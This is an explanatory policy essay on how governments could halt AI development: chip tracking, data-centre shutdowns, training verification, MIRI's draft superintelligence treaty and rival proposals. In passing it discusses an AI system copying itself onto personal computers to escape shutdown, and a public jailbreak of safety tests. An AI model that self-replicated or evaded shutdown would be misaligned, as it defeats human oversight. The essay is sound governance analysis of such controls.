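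The team considers it "uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. It adds that the same tools would help against terrorists who misuse AI and against the spread of dangerous models, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want them too. This argument is stronger for some parts of the Off Switch than for others. A government that worries only about terrorists and smugglers would still want to know where advanced chips are. It would have much less use for equipment that proves to China that no American data centre is training a larger model, which is also among the slowest equipment to build.

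The team lists the detailed design of the Off Switch as an open question, along with whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow. In its April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda, MIRI urges governments to start work anyway because the infrastructure could take years to build.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) break the task into 35 measures and rate the readiness of the technology for each, with 15 rated high, 12 medium and 8 low. A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains. For example, periodic inspections of data centres are rated high, although no treaty lets foreign inspectors in.

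### Finding the chips

The simplest way to track AI chips is a registry. Owners report which chips they hold and where, and inspectors visit to count a random sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set this up in less than a year if they were willing to admit inspectors.

Servers in known places can also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be busy. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another computer impersonate it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four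 years, partly because existing chips may not protect the key well enough against a determined government.

Location checks for AI chips have advanced a lot since July 2025, when Barnett and colleagues gave them the lowest grade. By May 2026, they had been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips that exist. Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify before Congress that week, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

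Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would require these chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. The chip industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

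The Act would supply only a small part of what a halt needs. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where many of the leading developers work. Its text also says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch, a point its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund emphasise on their page *The Chip Security Act*. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that companies might satisfy the Act with "periodic" audits, which would give cheaters time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

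The Act is also evidence of how long such measures take to put in place. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If it used the full year, the process would have taken more than two and a half years from the bill's introduction, even though the measure has support in both parties and the technology already works.

### Shutting down data centres and factories

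Cutting the power to a data centre takes little preparation. Other states could confirm the shutdown by measuring the building's power use or looking for heat. The main difficulty is the disruption. Many businesses may depend on the AI systems, and the building may also run services that have nothing to do with AI, so Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI chips in separate buildings.

Shutting down data centres would not stop an AI system that had already copied itself onto personal computers. Barnett and colleagues therefore suggest research into turning off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyberweapons. They concede that stopping such a system may be impossible.

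Governments could also stop the production of new chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and rival states could use satellites and electricity data to check that the factories had closed, without seeing anyone's code. Barnett and colleagues think stopping production early enough could delay dangerous AI by decades, but they expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. At a steady pace, it would have grown about fivefold from July 2025, when their paper came out, to December 2026.

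### Checking what the chips are doing

Most plans for a halt would let people keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to tell whether computers were running existing models or training new ones. This is the hardest technical problem, because both tasks use the same basic arithmetic.

One solution is to check samples of the training. A company records its training data, its settings and the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors then repeat short stretches of the training on other computers and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take one to five years to develop. Both sides would need to trust the data centre used for the checks not to leak the company's secrets, and nobody knows how to guarantee that when one side distrusts the makers of the chips.

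Inspectors would also add up the verified computing and check whether the unexplained remainder was enough for a forbidden training run. Computing is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a company might report a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could cheat by claiming to have repeated calculations while using the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else.

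A cruder method needs no access to code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions takes perhaps a hundred chips that send out only text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit the connections between the groups. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do this within a year using existing equipment. But the limits might also block image and video generation, and better methods of training across slow connections could make them ineffective.

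For the longer term, engineers have proposed putting a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or block unapproved work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing these devices and fitting them to existing chips would take one to three years, and that building the same functions into new chips and replacing enough of the old ones would take two to five years.

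*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such tools with human sources into six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations on its own. The three technical layers are chip features, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some security features are already common in AI chips because they protect customers' data. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all three technical layers until engineers make much more progress. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews and spying, which could offer some assurance with little preparation.

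### Restricting research

If researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, limits on chips gradually stop working, so MIRI's proposals also restrict research. Small experiments are very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to make about half of the innovations behind two leading models. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

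Scher lists 28 possible ways to check for forbidden research. Some have precedents. Since 1978, American regulators have stationed inspectors full-time at every nuclear power plant, and governments could do the same at AI companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has ever done so. Other ideas, such as having an AI system read all of a company's code and report only violations, need more development.

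The number of people to watch is fairly small for now. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands of researchers worldwide, and he guesses that making their work illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it could soon be out of date because AI systems, which are easy to copy and hide, are taking over more of the research.

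### Whistleblowers and legal authority

Whistleblower programmes are among the easiest parts of a halt to prepare, because a democracy could set them up by law without any new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who reveal secret AI projects, with asylum for them and their families. Nobody knows how well these incentives would work in a state that keeps its project small and staffs it with loyal people.

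Officials also need legal power to order a halt. Without it they have to improvise, as Germany did with its reactors and the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from later that year, deals with powers to shut down single models, not the whole industry. Domestic legislation can pass within weeks if the text is ready, as the PATRIOT Act did. An international inspectorate would probably take years to negotiate, as the nuclear safety convention did after Chernobyl.

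### What cannot wait for an incident

Legislators may spend a year or two on a subject after a crisis, so suppose the policy window lasts 18 months. Work on a component that takes L months to build must then start no later than 18 − L months after the incident, or before the incident if that number is negative. The table applies this formula to Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Component | Lead time | Latest start |
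|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, shutdown of data centres, limits on connections | Under 1 year | 6 months after the incident |
| Joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving data centres | Under 2 years | 6 months before |
| Secure devices fitted to existing chips | 1–3 years | Between 6 months after and 18 months before |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | 6 to 30 months before |
| Repeating samples of training | 1–5 years | Between 6 months after and 42 months before |
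| New chips with built-in controls | 2–5 years | 6 to 42 months before |

If the incident happened in January 2028, the window would close in July 2029. Work on new chips would have to begin by July 2027 on the faster estimate, and should have begun by July 2024 on the slower one.

These estimates are rough. They date from November 2024 and assume strong commitment from governments, and Nvidia's progress suggests that the estimate for location checks was somewhat pessimistic for ordinary commercial use. The 18-month deadline is also stricter than necessary. Governments must pass the laws and commit the money while the political window is open, but an agency can finish the work afterwards, since agencies tend to last longer than the alarm that led to their creation.

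A late start would not rule out a halt. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could begin one without secure devices by letting inspectors read companies' code or by switching the chips off. But such a halt would be more expensive and intrusive, and so harder to sustain.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could keep to a pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can hold for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The exact figures depend on the example, but they suggest that if countries start late on secure devices that would make monitoring cheaper, and the devices take three years to arrive, the agreement could collapse before they are ready.

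A window of a few weeks would leave even less time to prepare. An official could order a shutdown within days only if the legal power already existed and somebody knew where the chips were. A chip registry is therefore urgent even though it takes less than a year to set up, and it becomes harder to complete as more chips are sold. Scher and Thiergart also list trusted data centres, secure devices and protection against the theft of AI models as things to start early. Limits on connections between chips can more easily wait, provided engineers have tested them.

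### Objections to building it first

Governments could also use the same machinery for surveillance or to concentrate power. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a treaty with equal duties for all members and collective enforcement would be safer than a halt imposed by whichever country won the race, but it still rates the risk of bad lock-in under an Off Switch as medium, no better than under today's light regulation. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only operations with thousands of chips, analysing the data without revealing companies' secrets, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

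These safeguards would protect people who own a few computers fairly well but do less for researchers. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on work computers, though he warns that some of his ideas may prove undesirable. If training becomes more efficient, it will be harder to tell from chips who is breaking the rules, and governments will be tempted to watch people more closely instead.

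Chips already sold are another weakness. Dorsey writes that "we have no idea where they go", and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Secure devices cannot help with chips that nobody can find. Supporters reply that new chips are much easier to track from the factory, and that they will make up most of the world's computing power after a few years of rapid growth. Their argument is a good reason to begin tracking now, but it does not address the risk that a state has already hidden enough chips for a dangerous project.

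More efficient training makes that hidden stock more useful every year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the run would need only 30. Restrictions on research could slow this down, but nobody has shown that they would stop it. MIRI itself warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands first. The ability to halt AI by controlling chips is therefore most useful in its early years, and a government that builds it slowly may no longer control enough chips to enforce a halt.

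Governments might also become complacent. A leader who believes that AI development can be stopped at any time has less reason to stop it early and could wait too long. Governments could decide in advance which abilities would trigger a halt, such as an AI system copying itself without help, but they can move these thresholds when a valuable model is about to cross them. Scher and Thiergart expect the capacity to halt AI to make a halt more likely, because good verification has encouraged past agreements by removing the fear that the other side would cheat. For now, complacency is the smaller danger, since hardly any government is close to ordering a halt that having an Off Switch could lead it to postpone.

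## MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

A lasting halt would need the consent of at least the United States and China, and their negotiators would need a draft to start from. The fullest available draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Under its fifteen articles, the two countries would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, monitors AI chips and restricts AI research. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which the authors think could take decades.

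### Why MIRI wrote it without political support

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. It wrote the draft partly because people in government had asked for something concrete. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces an earlier version, reports that members of both the House and the Senate wanted to know which legislative proposals would help. MIRI also thinks governments could change their minds quickly, and it wants an agreement "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists". It suggests that a crisis could create that will, but so could a near miss, a surge of public support or better-informed policymakers.

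MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, and it sketches six stages. First, the United States and China would jointly declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then warn each other of major training runs, test ways of checking compliance with a limit, and only later sign the agreement. In the last two stages, the world solves the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then builds it. MIRI stresses that its staff are "not policy experts" and expects negotiators to revise the numbers and probably to split the text into several agreements.

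### Where the provisions come from

Most of the provisions have precedents in arms control treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. START I and the INF Treaty reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles.

| Part | Articles | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | I–II | NPT; Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |
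| Limits on training | IV, XIII | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974); Washington Naval Treaty (1922); START I (1991) |
| Control of chips | V–VII | START I; INF Treaty (1987); Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA inspections |
| Limits on research | VIII–IX | US Atomic Energy Act (1946); a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
| Governing body, inspections and disputes | III, X–XI | IAEA's board; Chemical Weapons Convention; ABM Treaty (1972) |
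| Use of force | XII | UN Charter; action against Iraq's and Iran's weapons programmes |
| Amendment and withdrawal | XIV–XV | NPT; Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions; Outer Space Treaty |

MIRI points out that a precedent shows only that governments once accepted a similar rule, not that the rule would work for AI.

### The ban and the limits on training

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone develop it on their territory. It also forbids work that would "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows which step would be the last safe one. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with abilities so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. Article II therefore treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so in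 practice the ban depends on the numbers in the text:

- New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
- For permitted runs above 10²² FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
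- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.

These limits are well below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was then close to the frontier, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a run at the 10²⁴ limit would have cost about a million dollars. One precedent for setting a limit below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty, which made its members scrap dozens of large warships. But the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI models of any size, and the coalition could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

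MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits the computing used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Developers can estimate the computing in advance, but they learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. However, nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would require. Researchers can predict how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as computing grows, but those errors are hard to translate into real-world abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore calls it "a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

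### How far an unmonitored cluster could get

Article V gives members 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Machines in different buildings count as one group if they work together. Article VI extends the tracking to newly made chips, and Article VII requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

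The size limit is meant to make an illegal training run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. The time needed is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues assume about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, because developers can also train models in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast.

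| Limit | At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | At about 10¹⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval required) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on post-training) | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new training) | 5 years | 2 years |

On either assumption, the largest unmonitored cluster is too slow to reach the 10²⁴ limit in a practical amount of time. The post-training limit is much easier to break. The owner of 16 chips could download a leading open model and train it past the limit within months, and inspectors would have no right to visit. MIRI considers halving the permitted cluster to 8 chips, but this would only double the time needed. It would also make enforcement harder, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find even clusters of 16.

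### Restrictions on research

A single discovery can undermine a limit on computing by reducing the amount needed to train an equally capable model. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced that amount about sevenfold by itself. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A division of the coalition would class each topic as "controlled" or "banned". It would monitor controlled research, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

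The American precedent is legally uncertain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same free-speech challenge and affect many more people.

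The article is also vague about which research it covers. It applies to work that would "significantly increase" general abilities, and leaves the coalition to decide what that means. When a reader asked about this, a co-author replied that they did not yet have good answers on the details. The training limits depend on this part of the draft, which is one of the least finished.

### Two governments with a veto

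An Executive Council would run the coalition and decide by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though it could add others. Below it, a technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and update the limits, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to treaties such as the NPT. It accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States and the agency, and MIRI suggests copying that arrangement.

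The consensus rule creates a serious gap. A member that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice, but the council must approve it unanimously. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Under the MIRI draft, either country could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement.

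The draft agreement compensates by relying on the two countries' intelligence services. Each country would run its own checks, receive everything the technical body learns, and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. An earlier version gave more of this work to a central international authority. The change makes the agreement easier for the great powers to accept, but if one of them cheated, the other would have to act largely on its own evidence.

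### States that refuse to join

Countries that joined the agreement could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Other countries could not normally buy the chips, but they could rent computing power from monitored data centres. MIRI expects this offer, backed by pressure from the United States and China, to get nearly every country to join.

If a state refuses the agreement and tries to build superintelligence, Article XII permits sanctions and then "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state taking these actions must try other measures first, except in emergencies. It must also publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not annex territory. Other members agree not to retaliate. Abecassis, a co-author, calls the arrangement a defensive military coalition and compares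 it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

The article justifies early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed how far this allows a state to strike first. Members could waive their objections by signing, but non-members could still object. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States and China could veto criticism of their own strikes. The draft states these powers explicitly, while similar treaties leave them unspoken, on the reasoning that a clear threat deters better and written conditions discourage abuse. That argument is reasonable, but the explicit wording is also easy for opponents of a halt to quote.

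### What goes out of date

The training limits will become outdated before the rest of the agreement. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication and set the limits low partly for that reason. A year has now passed, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 kept the same limits.

The damage depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three or four a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how its author averages the data. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One reader of the post replied that estimates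 based on benchmark scores probably exaggerate the progress.

If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit that permits the same ability after t years is 10²⁴ ÷ gᵗ operations. The table gives this limit for three values of g, and the time 16 H100 chips would take to reach it at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each.

| Yearly fall | Equivalent limit after one year | Equivalent limit after two years |
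|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP (20 months) | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP (7 months) |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²² FLOP (3 months) | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (5 days) |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP (1 month) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP (12 hours) |

At the slowest rate, the draft would still work after two years if negotiators lowered the numbers. At the 20-fold rate, people with unmonitored chips could train in days what the draft is meant to put out of reach, and no realistic limit on cluster size would prevent this. The table probably overstates the problem, because savings measured on large models may not carry over fully to small ones. But it shows that negotiators could not sign the text unchanged. A better draft would leave the numbers blank and explain how to calculate them at the time of signing.

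Once the agreement was in force, its research restrictions should slow the rate at which the limits go out of date. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, which would help keep out new discoveries. The technical body would also test new models to see whether the limits needed to change. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. If Washington and Beijing disagreed, the old limit would stand. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large enough majority can tighten the limits for everyone.

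Another assumption in the draft has become dated, and updating the numbers would not fix it. In August 2025 MIRI judged that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training and lets people keep running old models. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. MIRI had already warned that once AI can automate much of AI development, governments will also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more intrusive monitoring and may not be possible.

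The draft agreement is also incomplete. It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring factories and the rules for destroying chips to annexes that nobody has written. None of its fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although the 120-day deadline for declaring chips runs from the day the agreement takes effect. Diplomats could draft such a clause quickly, but the annexes would take much longer, and specialists could usefully write them now.

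### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

Critics have complained that the agreement has no exit plan. This could mean that a member cannot leave or that the halt cannot end.

Article XV lets a member leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. The conditions for leaving go further than any the authors found in earlier treaties. A state must first hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. A small country might have no choice but to comply, but nobody could make the United States or China dismantle its data centres before leaving. When a reader called the terms undercooked, a co-author admitted to having little confidence in the details, but said that leaving would not be very attractive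 because a country outside the agreement would lose access to chips or risk having its AI projects disrupted.

The record of earlier treaties gives reason for concern. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. The NPT has lasted much better, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The MIRI draft is more like the bilateral treaties, because it depends on two rivals both wanting it to continue.

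None of the articles specifies when the halt should end. The accompanying report suggests some conditions: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. The Executive Council could then raise the limits, but only if both countries agreed. Either government could therefore prolong the halt by withholding its agreement, whereas a sunset clause would let either one end the halt by refusing to renew it.

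In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on weapons, warships and the environment and found that none listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end, so the omission in MIRI's draft is normal. But Finke thinks governments would want a clearer path out of an AI agreement, because they may change their minds about the risks and benefits sooner than they would on other subjects. Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the members would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began catching up.

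Good conditions for lifting a halt are hard to write. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted the halt after the first result would have lifted it too early.

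Finke's timetable avoids a halt that nobody can lift, but makes a premature end much more likely. AI companies would know the date and could prepare for it, as Finke acknowledges. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A possible compromise is to adopt Finke's new organisation and its deadline, but keep the limits in force until the members agree on something else.

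### The Plan A alternative

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to control AI development together without stopping it completely. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published it in full in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a "wish list" rather than a prediction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, places it halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, governments in Plan A's story hurriedly improvise a crude deal and then build it into a mature system.

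Critics of the MIRI draft responded in an online discussion soon after it came out. They would let developers continue up to the most capable AI systems that people can confidently control, and then use those systems to help with alignment research. One of them had taken part in several war games of such agreements and reported that the agreements often broke down. If a halt might collapse after a few years, the safety research completed before then matters more than the length of the halt, and a ban on AI research would slow that work too. The critics also thought MIRI had no good exit plan, because its draft does little to produce the knowledge that would justify lifting the halt.

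A defender of the draft replied that it creates a body that can change the rules once researchers have produced convincing evidence of safety, and that more specific conditions would be guesswork today. Another suggested that safety researchers who needed more computing could ask that body for it. Article IV partly supports them, because it lets the coalition authorise safety evaluations above the normal limits, but this exception is much narrower than a programme to build more capable research assistants.

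Scher and colleagues address the main disagreement in their report, arguing that early human-level AI systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with the task. They call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". The critics accept that there is a risk but think careful tests could keep it small, in which case a complete halt would give up the best available tool. If MIRI is right, however, Plan A would create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

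The MIRI draft shares an enforcement problem with Plan A, under which each country threatens to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that China would carry out this threat if the United States broke the deal. The United States would destroy China's data centres in return, and could move its own most advanced models to safety first. China would suffer a certain and enormous economic loss without catching up. MIRI's Article XII also depends on threats against data centres. Scher and colleagues assume that leaders who had signed such an agreement would see superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life, which would make losing data centres the lesser harm. The threat therefore works only while leaders on both sides keep believing that superintelligence is so dangerous.

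### The compute cap treaty and conditional treaties

Miotti (2023) published a treaty text before MIRI did. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The treaty also explicitly bans human-level AI. It is much shorter than MIRI's and leaves verification largely to an agency that the members promise to negotiate later.

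It is more complete in other respects. It specifies that it would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification, and that the future agency could lift the cap only given "compelling evidence" that people can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Members must also develop plans to detect and stop a dangerous training run, and test them regularly. Adding this last requirement to MIRI's draft would be easy and useful, since governments could start the exercises before agreeing on any limit.

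MIRI's draft agreement has the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit as Miotti's treaty, though MIRI published it two years later. Even if the computing needed to reach a given capability falls only threefold a year, a training run of that size in late 2025 could achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023. Miotti's treaty requires yearly reviews because the limits would have to fall over time, but nobody has signed it, so no reviews have taken place.

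Other proposals would leave most AI development alone until it crossed a danger threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several of them and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", in which models above a computing threshold would undergo audits and a network of safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Some of the proposals it reviews have several thresholds. In one, by Bilge, only an international laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In another, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the top threshold is an "unacceptable" level of risk, and development above it stops until adequate safety measures exist.

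A conditional treaty is easier to sign before a crisis because, like the duty to warn of nuclear accidents, it requires little of governments at first. The hard decision comes later, when a valuable model approaches the threshold and its developer disputes the evidence. Setting the threshold in FLOP would prevent much of that dispute, but the number would go out of date while the treaty sat unused, just as MIRI's limits do. The largest training runs of 2025 used about twenty times as much computing as Bilge's absolute limit. The campaign group PauseAI proposed a threshold based on ability, covering models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, but companies passed that level long ago too.

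## Chatham House's off-the-shelf agreements and the advocates' checklists

The sole purpose of MIRI's draft treaty is to stop the development of superintelligence. Governments facing an AI crisis may want a narrower agreement, such as one that requires them to share evidence or temporarily limits one kind of system. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, advises governments to prepare short agreements that they can combine to suit whatever happens.

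Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues set out this advice in March 2026 in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They think enforceable international rules on AI are close to impossible today because the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty and China will not let outsiders examine the inner workings of its models. A crisis could make cooperation a better option than inaction, but only for a limited time. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

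### Three crises and what they produced

Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed crisis experts in 2025 and studied three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and adopted the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

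The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but little changed elsewhere. No international body had authority over cyberattacks. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments argued about who was to blame.

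Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis leads to lasting rules when people see it as a shared threat, somebody has recognised authority to act, institutions exist to carry out decisions, and the main governments' incentives align. These conditions resemble those drawn from nuclear accidents and the ozone layer, and they rest on similarly few cases. Of the paper's cases, only the financial crisis led to substantial international rules. The paper also credits WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but UN experts had developed those norms by 2015, before the attack. An AI accident might also hurt one country far more than its rivals, and the financial crisis offers little guidance for that situation.

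Wilkinson and colleagues have several kinds of AI crisis in mind. A small group could use AI to engineer a pathogen, or plotters could combine propaganda, faked videos of national leaders and cyberattacks in a coup. An autonomous weapon could choose the wrong target and start a war. The main AI providers could all fail at once and disrupt banks, hospitals and food supplies. After that kind of failure, governments would build backup systems and would have little reason to halt AI development.

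### Agreements in parts

Chatham House lists three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement. States must settle its scope, main duties and wording while drafting it. Its parts must be modular, so governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies should help enforce it, since a crisis leaves little time to build new ones. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

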